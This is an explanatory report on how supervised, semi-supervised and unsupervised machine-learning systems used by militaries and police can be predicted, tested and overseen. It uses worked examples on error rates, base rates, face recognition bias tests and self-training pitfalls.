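# Predictability and oversight of supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning in military and police systems

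## Supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning, and what it means to predict and oversee them

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer derives a rule from data. A conventional programmer writes out the instructions for solving a problem, whereas a machine-learning developer gathers data that represent the problem and fits a mathematical model to them (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022, *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*). Armed forces, intelligence services and police use such models to find vehicles in aerial images, match faces, sift communications and pick out people for closer scrutiny. Learning is supervised, semi-supervised or unsupervised depending on how much information about the right answers developers give the computer.

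Many of these models sit inside decision-support systems, which recommend a target, a suspect or a course of action to a person who formally decides. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), militaries have had such systems since the 1970s. Engineers used to write the systems' rules by hand and now mostly train them on data. One product may mix several techniques. Palantir's data platform MetaConstellation, for example, combines models that detect objects in images, models that parse text, and alert rules that users write. Wood and colleagues conclude that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another, and that critics should name the system they mean. Overseers therefore need to establish whether a model had labels in training, whether it keeps changing in use, and whether anyone can explain its outputs. These are separate questions,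 though people often treat them as one, and any combination of answers is possible.

### Features, labels, scores and thresholds

Suppose a customs service keeps records on eight drivers. Both the drivers and the figures are fictional.

| Driver | Border trips per month | Average stay (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 48 |
| B | 1 | 40 |
| C | 2 | 44 |
| D | 2 | 36 |
| E | 8 | 3 |
| F | 9 | 2 |
| G | 8 | 4 |
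| H | 4 | 14 |

Each column holds a feature, a measured property of a case that the model receives as input. Somebody chose these two features and left out others, such as the time of day or the route, and no learning method can recover information the service did not record.

A label is the answer attached to a training example, here "courier" or "not a courier". The table has no labels, so it does not show whether driver E carries parcels for a smuggling ring or teaches piano across the border twice a week. A label has to come from outside the data, from a search of the car, a court's verdict or an analyst's opinion, and it is only as reliable as that source.

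The model is the rule that turns features into an output. The output is often a numerical score for each case, and the threshold is the score above which the system flags the case. In a very simple model, the score could be the number of trips. A threshold of 6 then flags E, F and G, a threshold of 3 adds H, and a threshold of 8 leaves only F. People changed the list of suspects by moving the threshold, while the model stayed the same.

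### What each kind of learning receives and returns

In supervised learning, every training example carries a label that gives the right answer. If officers have searched all eight cars and found contraband with E, F and G, the computer looks for a rule that reproduces those findings. "More than six trips a month" does so without a mistake, and so does "an average stay under nine hours". But the first rule would classify a ninth driver with seven trips and an average stay of 20 hours as a courier, and the second would not. Designers can use the labels to count a rule's mistakes on the known cases, but the labels don't determine how the rule will treat a driver unlike those eight.

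Semi-supervised learning works from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Say the officers have searched only two cars and know that E is a courier and A is not. In a simple method, the unlabelled driver closest to any labelled driver takes that driver's label, and this step repeats until everyone has a label. If one trip and one hour count as equal distances, G takes the label "courier" from E, and F follows. C takes "not a courier" from A, B takes it from C, and D from B. A's label reaches D through the drivers between them, since D lies 12 units from A but only about 4 from B. H comes last and takes the label "courier" from G, who is nearly 11 units away, while D is 22 away. Nobody has searched H's car, so the label rests on an assumption that drivers with similar habits do similar work.

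A security service may have even less information, with only a handful of confirmed members of a network and no confirmed outsiders. Positive-unlabelled learning is the form of semi-supervised learning used when the only labelled cases are known positives and the rest are an unknown mixture of positives and negatives. With E as the only known courier, the same distances rank the others G, F, H, D, B, C, A. The ranking has no natural cutoff, and the service has no confirmed innocent driver on whom to test a threshold.

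Unsupervised learning uses no labels. An analyst could use it to sort the drivers into groups (clustering) or to score how unusual each one is (anomaly detection). The output is a group number or a score, and a person has to add any label such as "courier". These methods suit problems for which no labels exist. *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (Voutaz, 2025), a review for the Swiss defence procurement office, gives the example of encrypted communications. Analysts cannot read the messages, but they can model who contacts whom as a network and look for abnormal changes over time.

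Self-supervised pretraining also needs no human labelling, but it does have right answers, which developers make from the data. For example, a developer could hide D's average stay and predict it from the drivers with similar numbers of trips. Those drivers, A, B and C, average 44 hours, so the prediction is eight hours above the true figure of 36. Eight rows are far too few for this to be useful, but the same procedure produces a large language model when the data are billions of sentences and the hidden item is the next word. Developers then adapt this general model to particular jobs, often with labelled examples.

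### Errors and the base rate

Counting a system's errors requires knowing the truth about each case. The hit rate is the share of the sought group that the system flags, and the miss rate is the share of that group it does not flag. The false positive rate, or false alarm rate, is the share of everyone else that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who belong to the sought group.

If E, F and G are the true couriers, the model that counts trips catches all three at a threshold of 3, but it also flags H, one of five innocent drivers. Its hit rate is 100%, its false positive rate 20% and its precision 75%. At a threshold of 8 it flags only F, so its precision rises to 100% but its miss rate rises to two thirds.

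Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of the population that really belongs to the sought group. Multiplying the base rate by the hit rate gives the share of the population that the system flags rightly. Multiplying the rest of the population by the false positive rate gives the share that it flags wrongly. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

precision = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

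A system with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false positive rate might screen a population of one million that contains 100 targets.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%, so about one flagged person in 112 is a target. A perfect hit rate would raise precision only to 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise it to about 8%. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in 11,000 innocent people.

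In a trial where half the people were targets, the formula would give the same system a precision of 98.9%. The result differs from the one on the street only because the population is different. An official who hears "99% precise" therefore needs to ask what share of the test cases were targets.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse guide. It is 99.0% in the worked case, but a system that flagged nobody would score 99.99%. In *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, a glossary drawn from an expert panel, Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) note that accuracy is useful when all classes matter equally, and that classes of very unequal size can skew it.

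All these measures require labels at some point. The developers of an unsupervised model can report how many people it flags, but they cannot calculate its hit rate or precision until someone investigates a sample of cases and determines which people it should have flagged.

### Predictability and understandability

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) wrote that people want an intelligent system to do what they expect, and for reasons they can understand. Predictability is how well people can say beforehand what a system will do in the conditions of its use. Understandability is how well they can tell why it produced a given output.

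Doyle and colleagues distinguish predictability from reliability because a failure can itself be predictable. A camera system that fails whenever there is fog is unreliable in fog, but its operators can plan around that. Conversely, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* that a system free of design errors may still produce outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted and unforeseeable at the time of deployment. For example, a model built to flag unusual border traffic might correctly flag several hundred families on a festival weekend, because that traffic is unusual.

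Predictability also covers two kinds of foresight. Doyle and colleagues' entry on the term, which cites Holland Michel's study, includes both how accurately a system performs relative to its training data and whether people can anticipate its behaviour. The first can be called technical predictability, which is whether the system performs in use as it did in testing. The second is operational predictability, which is whether the people in charge can foresee the particular things it will do in a given place on a given day. If the system with the 1% false positive rate keeps exactly that rate at a new border crossing, its technical predictability is excellent. The officer in charge can expect about 10,000 false flags per million people, but still does not know whom they will fall on, or whether they will fall mostly on one village. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 paper, similarly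 applies the term at different scales, to anything from the result of a single user's query to the direction of the whole field.

Technical predictability tends to fall when the data a system encounters in use differ from the data it was tested on, which is known as distribution shift. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, describes a model trained on thousands of pictures of ships that fails to recognise one because the weather has changed. Such a model may perform very well under certain conditions and fail outside them. In war, it is hard to keep a system within those conditions. When announcing a later report by Holland Michel on data problems, UNIDIR warned that conflict produces harsh, shifting and adversarial conditions, in which autonomous systems will inevitably suffer failures that nobody can anticipate individually.

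The usual metaphor for a system that is hard to understand is the black box, which *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), following Holland Michel, describes as a system whose inputs and outputs people know but whose internal process they cannot see. A black box can be quite predictable. An image recogniser may keep a steady error rate over years of similar pictures even though no engineer can explain how it tells a truck from a bus. A perfectly transparent rule can also have results that are hard to predict. Anyone can understand "flag drivers with more than six trips", but how many drivers it flags next month depends on whether a factory across the border starts hiring.

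Unpredictability and lack of explanation also cause different practical problems. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats unpredictability mainly as a problem for verification, because testers cannot try every condition and a small change in input may change the output greatly. It treats lack of explanation separately, as an obstacle to diagnosing failures and to the trust of operators and commanders. Still, explanation can help with prediction. Puscas imagines an uncrewed ground vehicle that has often encountered trees near warehouses and comes to rely on that association. The vehicle would do well in tests on similar terrain, but an engineer who could see what its navigation depended on would expect trouble at a warehouse without trees.

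According to Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, both qualities vary with the surroundings and with how well the people involved can understand the system. A manufacturer therefore cannot give a fixed number for either. A model that its developers can predict fairly well may confuse the staff who use it on a night shift.

### Oversight before, during and after use

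Oversight is the ability of responsible people to set limits on a system before use, check or stop it during use, and examine and correct it afterwards. Spazian and colleagues stress that many critical decisions about force come well before anyone activates a weapon, and others long after its deployment, though discussion of military AI often focuses on human control during use.

At the border, the decisions before use include which features to record, whose records to search, where to set the threshold and what happens to a flagged driver. Officials can also limit the system to one crossing or one month. This stage depends mostly on predictability. If officials have sound error rates and a fair estimate of the base rate, they can predict the 10,000 false flags before officers stop any cars and decide that the scheme is not worth running.

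During use, a person may review each flag or monitor the whole system and be able to halt it. If the system only makes recommendations, the reviewer may catch a mistake that no one foresaw, provided they have enough time and some information besides the score. Reviewing the 10,089 flags in the worked case at ten minutes each would take one officer 42 forty-hour weeks.

Afterwards, investigators need to know why the system acted as it did. Spazian and colleagues add that they also need to know whether the people behind it reasonably anticipated the effects and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm. Understandability matters most at this stage, and good records do not guarantee it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, writing about civil liability for robots and drones, find that even in the best case, where the defendant hands over documentation, training data and logs, an expert would still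 have difficulty proving a fault or defect. Following up every flag gives the precision, which is the share of flags that were right, but not the miss rate, because the ten targets the system missed are among 989,911 people whom nobody investigated.

Spazian and colleagues also describe a paradox about blame. It may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a technical failure that no one could have specifically anticipated. But everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, and knowing this may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. If so, much of the responsibility lies in the decision to deploy the system and in the limits that people set, or failed to set, when they made it.

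### Frozen and self-updating systems

It is tempting to think of an unsupervised model as something that goes on discovering patterns as it runs, and might therefore treat the same person differently tomorrow. Usually this is a mistake about when the discovery takes place. Suppose an analyst runs a clustering program once, leaving H aside, and obtains a long-stay group with an average of 1.5 trips and 42 hours and a short-stay group with an average of 8.3 trips and 3 hours. The analyst then freezes the model, so that from now on it only assigns each new driver to the nearer average. A driver with seven trips and a five-hour stay goes into the short-stay group today, and will next year. A frozen unsupervised model returns the same output for the same input, exactly as a frozen supervised one does. (Some models, including most chatbots, draw random numbers while producing an output, and for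 those the statement holds only if the operators fix the random numbers too. That has nothing to do with labels either.)

The designers could not state beforehand which patterns the program would find. A person can guess when the data have two columns, but with two hundred, no one can say in advance whether the groups will follow smuggling, shift work or family visits. Puscas distinguishes the specification that designers build into a system from the one that its observed behaviour reveals. In supervised learning, the designers' specification includes examples of the intended answers, so testers can compare it with the system's observed behaviour. For a clustering program, the designers' specification may consist of little more than a measure of similarity and a number of groups. But once the run is over and the model is frozen, overseers can examine the groups before anyone acts on them.

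A self-updating system takes that opportunity away, or at least keeps reopening the question. Whether a system updates itself is independent of whether it had labels:

| | Frozen after training | Self-updating in use |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | A truck recogniser that stays fixed after release | A truck recogniser that retrains every night on analysts' corrections |
| Without labels | Driver groups from a single run, with new drivers assigned to them | Driver groups that the system recomputes every night from the latest crossings |

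Explainability also does not follow the table's division between types of learning. Anyone can understand how drivers are grouped by two features, but the truck recogniser may be a black box even though it was trained on labelled data.

A system that keeps learning while in use undermines testing in a way that training without labels does not. In *Part 1* of a discussion of autonomous systems and safety, Winfield (2017) observes that certification assumes the system will never change, so any later learning invalidates the certification. The *Summer Study on Autonomy*, a US defence study quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), called conventional testing capabilities "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) also warns that a self-adaptive system may alter its own parameters beyond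 what its operators can monitor or control.

A frozen model does not adapt when conditions change. If smugglers change their habits or a new bridge opens, a rule that fitted last year's drivers can fit this year's badly. Voutaz calls this concept drift and illustrates one remedy, in which engineers add a new model to the existing set when drift occurs. A frozen model stays consistent, but its error rates shift as conditions change. A self-updating model may follow those changes, but its earlier test results go out of date. An organisation can limit both problems by updating in steps, freezing each new version and testing it before release. Tests of a supervised model can start from newly labelled cases, whereas for an unsupervised model somebody has to look at the new groups and work out what they are.

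## Supervised learning: what labels let a designer specify and test

Designers of a supervised model use some of their labelled examples to build it and keep others to test it. Each example is a pair, such as an aerial photograph and an analyst's note of whether it shows a truck, or a photograph of a face and the person's identity.

### From labelled pairs to a working rule

Write the features of case i as xᵢ and its label as yᵢ. The designers choose a family F of candidate rules, such as all rules of the form "more than k trips a month", or all possible settings of a neural network with a given layout. They also choose a loss L, which puts a cost on each answer. In the simplest version a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0. The computer then looks for the rule f with the smallest average loss on the m training pairs:

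chosen rule = the f in F that minimises (1/m) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over i = 1 to m

For the eight border drivers, the rule "more than six trips" has an average loss of 0, while "more than three trips" wrongly flags H and so has an average loss of 1/8. A computer can try every rule in a family that small. For a neural network, it instead starts from random settings and adjusts them in many small steps, most of which slightly lower the average loss.

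Designers can set priorities through the loss. If they think a wrongful stop is worse than a missed courier, they can weight a false flag ten times as heavily as a miss. Because the loss is averaged over all training pairs, a rule that fails on every member of a group supplying 1% of those pairs adds only one percentage point to the total error. Training does not require the rule to treat groups alike unless the designers add that requirement.

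A low loss on the training pairs is little evidence that a rule will work on new cases. A rule that stored the eight drivers and their labels would score perfectly on them but could not label a ninth. Designers therefore hold back some of the labelled pairs from training. They commonly train on one part, use a second to compare versions and set the threshold, and keep a third for a single test at the end.

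Face recognition adds a complication, because police want to find people whose photographs the developers never had. Developers therefore train a network to turn any face into a list of numbers, called a template, so that templates are similar only when they come from the same person. The labels identify which training photographs show the same person. In use, the software compares two templates and returns a similarity score. Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explained in *Face Recognition* (2026) that the system's owner sets the threshold for this score to implement a policy.

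### What a held-out test guarantees

Labelled pairs also let an outsider see what the designers meant. The instruction "detect military vehicles" does not specify whether a civilian lorry full of soldiers counts. Ten thousand labelled photographs settle many such cases, and an inspector can go through them, dispute a label, or ask why none were taken in snow. The inspector can also supply new labelled cases, run the model on them and count the mistakes.

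A result called Hoeffding's inequality tells the inspector how far to trust that count. Suppose the inspector draws n test cases independently from the population in which the system will work. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, the measured error rate lies within this distance of the true one:

sqrt( ln(2/d) / (2n) )

For n = 10,000 and d = 0.05, the margin is √(ln(40) / 20,000) = √(3.69 / 20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. With 100 cases, the margin is 13.6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

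The formula holds for any model, from a rule with one threshold to a network with billions of adjustable numbers, so an inspector can measure a model's error rate without knowing how it works. But the guarantee requires that nobody used the test cases to choose the rule. If designers try k versions on the same cases and keep the best, 2/d becomes 2k/d, and for a hundred versions the margin grows from 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points. The guarantee also requires that the conditions of use resemble those of the test. If they don't, no adjustment to the formula can correct for the difference, because the test contains no evidence about conditions it left out.

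A margin of 1.4 percentage points is also too coarse to show whether a system meets a police force's requirement of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 passers-by. By a statistical rule of thumb, if n independent cases produce no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 people without a false alert.

### Face searches in the Police National Database

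British police forces use version 5.5 of Cognitec's facial recognition software to compare photographs of unknown suspects with custody photographs in the Police National Database. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reports a test of this software on photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The volunteers described their own ethnicity and posed for several kinds of photograph, including selfies. The laboratory had first used these photographs for a Metropolitan Police study (National Physical Laboratory, 2023).

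The testers built a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture was in the database, and the software ranked the right picture first in 3,510 of them. They also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose picture was not in it. With no threshold, the software returns candidates in these searches too, and all of those candidates are wrong. The table shows the results with a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of searches for an absent person that returned at least one candidate.

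| Threshold | Hit rate | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall false positive rate was 2.7%, but it ranged from almost zero for white people to one search in ten for Black women. For Black men it was 0.4%. The standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, so an exact ratio between the Black and white rates would be unreliable, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives in the test, and it found 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black volunteers.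 The choice of threshold therefore determines whether the disparity appears in false positives or in missed matches.

People in the database who look like the suspect may become suspects themselves through a false positive. Officers check the candidates, but the laboratory measured only the software's performance, not whether officers rely too readily on its lists.

The laboratory could calculate these figures because every search photograph was labelled with the person's identity and group. It needed the identities to tell false candidates from correct ones, and the group labels to calculate any figure other than the 2.7%. A police force would struggle to find the disparity in its own search records, because in a real case the police do not know who is in the photograph.

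Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that forces had complained that a more accurate version of the software produced fewer potential suspects, and had successfully lobbied to use one with known bias. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data in Britain, the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Cognitec released the tested software, version 5.5, in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The results therefore describe what police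 were using, and are a poor guide to what current software can do. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that it has also had the laboratory test an algorithm from Idemia, which it intends to use in a new national matching service.

### Groups with too few test cases

Live face recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to a possible match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested Corsight's software on video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. During those deployments, 401 volunteers had walked past the cameras about ten times each, among the ordinary crowd. The testers used a watchlist of 180,000 faces, far longer than any police force had used, so that the software would make enough errors to measure.

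| Threshold | Hit rate | False alerts | Volunteers who set them off | False positive rate, Black women | False positive rate, white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 | 27 | 5.02% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | 10 | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | 3 | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 87% | 2 | 1 | 0.33% | 0% |
| 63 | 83% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

At settings of 50 and below, the differences between groups in false alerts were statistically significant. At 55, which some forces have used, the differences were not significant, and the laboratory classed the software as equitable. This is weak evidence of equity, because only three volunteers set off false alerts at 55, and the published rates imply that one Black woman caused five of the seven false alerts. The difference was in the same direction as at 50, but three people are too few for any statistical test to distinguish a real difference from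 chance in who volunteered.

The 60 Black women in the test made about 600 passes, but these are not independent, because a woman who resembles someone on the watchlist will tend to set off an alert each time she walks by. The laboratory rightly calculated a rate for each person and averaged those rates. By the rule of thumb, even if none of the 60 set off a false alert, up to about 5% of such women could still do so against a watchlist of this length.

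Real watchlists are shorter, so the laboratory estimated their false alert rates by assuming that false alerts fall in proportion to list length. This turns the overall rate of 0.17% at threshold 55 into about 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000. The laboratory's verdict at threshold 50 depends on the same assumption. For a list of 18,000, the estimated rate for Black women is 0.27%, above the 0.1% ceiling suggested in police guidance, and the laboratory classed the software as not equitable. For a list of 1,800, the estimate is 0.03% and the software passes. The assumption suits software that compares each face with every entry separately. However, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that some algorithms search differently and keep their false alarm rate nearly constant as the database grows. If Corsight's software worked that way, the real rates on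 short watchlists would be higher than these estimates.

In its own evaluation, which covers far more people, NIST searches 858,098 photographs of 654,431 people against a database of 349,746 people, grouped by sex and by four regions of birth. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are absent from the database return a false match, and applies that threshold to everyone. With one algorithm, about 40% of the equivalent searches for East Asian women returned a false match, a rate about 200 times higher. Part of the difference arises because the database holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, which creates more chances for a false match. Dividing by 3.4 still leaves a factor of about 60. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

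These false matches occur even with good photographs. NIST attributes them to developers who did not train their algorithms on diverse faces or train them to equalise the rates across groups. Missed matches result more from poor photographs, such as an underexposed photograph of a dark-skinned person, and their rates differ much less between groups. NIST advises buyers to know their particular algorithm and to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate.

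### When use differs from the test

A change in who gets searched can be a distribution shift. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results for the Cognitec software at a threshold of 0.70, using three different mixes of people. When each combination of sex and ethnicity had an equal number of searches, 34% of searches for people not in the database returned a candidate. This fell to 15% with the ethnic mix of the census and 13% with the mix of people whom police arrest. The software and the rates within each group were the same in all three calculations. An overseer who has the rates by group can calculate the overall rate for any town, which is a good reason to ask for them.

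The test also used only 180,000 photographs, whereas the real database has more than 19 million, as Wilding and Boffey report. If false positives grew with database size in the way the laboratory assumes for live watchlists, the 0.2% rate at threshold 0.85 would become roughly 20%. This calculation is rough, and the real database also has a different mix of people, but the possible increase is a reason not to apply the test's rates unchanged to national searches.

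Changes in the pictures themselves are harder to allow for. Grother argues that a recent leading algorithm will find a person in the database if the stored photograph is not too old and the new one lies within a "capture envelope" of acceptable pose, light, sharpness and so on. Both kinds of error can rise outside that envelope. Very small images can lead the software to match strangers to each other. When testers searched for people who had been photographed ten years earlier, in their early teens, one 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men.

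Even within the Corsight test, the hit rate at threshold 55 ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus, a slightly wider spread than between demographic groups. In a field study that University of Cambridge researchers carried out for Essex Police, the system identified only about half of the people on a watchlist, although false identifications were extremely rare, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The laboratory had set out to measure accuracy on faces that the system processed, and had asked its volunteers to walk through the camera's view without looking down at their phones. People in a street do not cooperate like that. These differences may explain some of the gap between 89% and about half, but the two figures alone are not enough to determine how much.

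According to Essex Police (2026), both studies found the software better at identifying Black men than any other group, but only the Cambridge result was statistically significant. Essex Police paused its use of the cameras after the Cambridge study.

Police could not have obtained the Cambridge figure from ordinary operations, because following up alerts gives the precision but not the miss rate. In 2024–25, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live facial recognition alerts were correct, a precision of 99.5%, according to the UK Parliament's research office, POST. In a British Transport Police trial at London stations, cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

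Militaries publish less, and their figures are rougher. In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental program for recognising missiles in sensor data. Engineers first gave it data from a sensor used to detect a single missile at an oblique angle. When they then gave it data from another sensor, used to detect several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program's confidence was 90%. This was a score the program attached to its answers, and nobody had checked it against labels. NIST similarly warns that a similarity score in face recognition is not the probability of a match. Only the labelled pictures from the second sensor revealed the error. The 25% figure came from a test, although Air Force Times later described it as accuracy in real conditions.

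The Pentagon uses Project Maven to analyse drone and satellite imagery. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that the system correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and under 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Its accuracy therefore depended heavily on conditions, but the figures don't include laboratory predictions, so they can't be used to judge how well testing forecast performance in service.

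Maven's managers had expected trouble of this kind. At an early deployment in 2017, the region had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training videos, as well as unfamiliar animals. The general in charge told Government Executive that this was why the team needed to refine the algorithm during the first five days (*The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists*, 2017). Like any updated model, the refined version would need a new test on labelled pictures from the region that the team had not used to refine it. A model may also show the Clever Hans effect, passing its test by using a shortcut that disappears in the field.

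### Labels that stand in for something else

A model can meet every condition of the guarantee and still predict the wrong thing. Suppose a city has two districts with 10,000 residents each, and 500 residents of each district commit a theft in a given year. Police patrol the northern district heavily and arrest 200 thieves there, but only 50 in the southern one. Developers want to predict theft but have no record of who stole, so they use arrests as the label. The model assigns a risk of 2% to northern residents and 0.5% to southern ones. A test on held-back arrest records confirms both figures, although the true risk of theft is 5% in each district. A larger test would estimate the arrest rates more precisely but would not reveal the error. If commanders then send more patrols north, next year's arrests will seem to confirm the model's predictions. Finding the mistake requires a measure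 of theft that does not depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims.

Face recognition has better labels than most police applications because testers photographed the volunteers themselves and know who they are. However, NIST has no record of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth as a substitute, choosing countries with little recent migration between continents to make the substitute more accurate. Its error rates for women born in West Africa may therefore not hold for Black women born in London. Identity labels can also be wrong. If a database lists one person under two identities, a correct match between the two photographs counts as a false positive.

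Identity can itself be a substitute for what officers want to know. The Metropolitan Police's 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests, according to POST. An alert counts as correct if the person on camera is the person in the watchlist photograph. Officers decided earlier to put that person on the watchlist, and no test of the software examines whether they should have.

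## Semi-supervised learning: searching a population from a few known cases

Testers of face recognition know who each of their volunteers is, but an agency looking for members of a secret network may hold records on millions of people and know whether someone is a member in only a dozen cases. Semi-supervised learning uses both the labelled and the unlabelled records, in the hope that the unlabelled ones make up for the missing labels.

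### Self-training

The simplest semi-supervised method is self-training. Developers train a model on the few labelled cases and run it on the unlabelled ones. If the model's confidence in an answer exceeds a chosen threshold, they add the case to the training data with that answer as its label, called a pseudo-label, and train again, as *Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) describes. They can repeat this for many rounds.

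For example, a model could classify the border drivers by their average stay alone. The service has searched two cars and knows that E, who stays 3 hours, is a courier and that A, who stays 48, is not. The model stores the average stay of each class and labels any driver whose stay is within 12 hours of one of those averages. In the first round, it labels F (2 hours), G (4) and H (14) as couriers and B, C and D as non-couriers. The courier average rises from 3 hours to 5.75.

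H is innocent. If we add two more innocent drivers, I and J, who stay 17 and 20 hours, both are too far from the original courier average for the model to label them at first. But driver I is 11.25 hours from the new average, so the model labels I a courier in the second round, which moves the average to 8 hours. Driver J is now exactly 12 hours away, so the model labels J a courier in the third round. With the two true labels alone, the 12-hour rule would have flagged one innocent driver. After self-training, it flags three, and the courier average is 10 hours, although no real courier stays longer than 4.

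A limit of 10 hours would have prevented this, because H would have stayed unlabelled. But the model would then have gained only F and G as couriers, both so close to E that they add almost nothing. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) describes the same trade-off between wrong pseudo-labels, which reinforce a model's errors, and a very strict threshold, which lets in mostly easy cases.

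The runaway process is usually called confirmation bias. *DualFete* (2025) describes it as a cycle in which a model becomes increasingly overconfident in its mistakes and harder to correct. Rising confidence is therefore not evidence that self-training is working.

Many methods try to break the cycle by how they set the threshold. According to *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), FixMatch uses one fixed threshold, FlexMatch a different one for each class, and FreeMatch one that adapts during training. The paper also reports that a learned correction of the pseudo-labels, used on its own with an adaptive threshold, did not improve results and could make them worse. Scarce labels make the problem harder. In the image experiments of *When Confidence Fails* (2025), threshold-based methods accepted pseudo-labels more readily as the number of true labels fell,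 and the number of false pseudo-labels surged. A service with a dozen known cases is at the low end of that range, where false pseudo-labels are most numerous.

### When unlabelled data help and when they do harm

Self-training relies on similar cases sharing a label. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of the field, calls this the smoothness assumption. Unlabelled records show which habits are common and where the gaps between them lie, which helps if a gap separates couriers from everyone else. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that self-training can turn a weak model into a strong one when the population is a mixture of suitable groups. But a piano teacher who crosses the border twice a week for three hours resembles the couriers, and a million more unlabelled records would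 not separate her from them.

Someone also has to decide what "similar" means. When one trip counted as much as one hour, H was closest to G and took the label "courier". If one trip counts as much as ten hours, the same records put H closest to D, and H takes the label "not a courier".

Unlabelled data can also contain cases that fit none of the developers' categories. In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models to sort small photographs into ten classes using 40 labelled images and 50,000 unlabelled ones. They then added images from other collections (outsiders) until these made up as much as half of the unlabelled pool. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on a test set without outsiders.

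| Outsiders making up half the pool | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| Photographs from a similar collection with 100 classes | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| Photographs from another similar collection | 63.4% | 68.4% |
| Pictures of house numbers | 70.5% | 69.4% |

Outsiders that resembled the real classes did the most damage. At the end of training, they passed the confidence threshold at only about 3% of the rate of genuine cases, yet FlexMatch still lost 15 percentage points. If analysts searching for couriers sorted people into "courier" and "ordinary resident", the equivalent outsiders might be journalists and aid workers.

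Test accuracy does not always reveal the damage. With house numbers in the pool, FixMatch's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but an index of how heavily its predictions were concentrated in a few classes almost quadrupled. Chen and colleagues call this accuracy masking. They compared a clean pool with a contaminated one, so their experiment does not show whether the 40 labels alone would have done better than either. The result still gives overseers a reason to ask what the unlabelled data contained, as well as for a test score.

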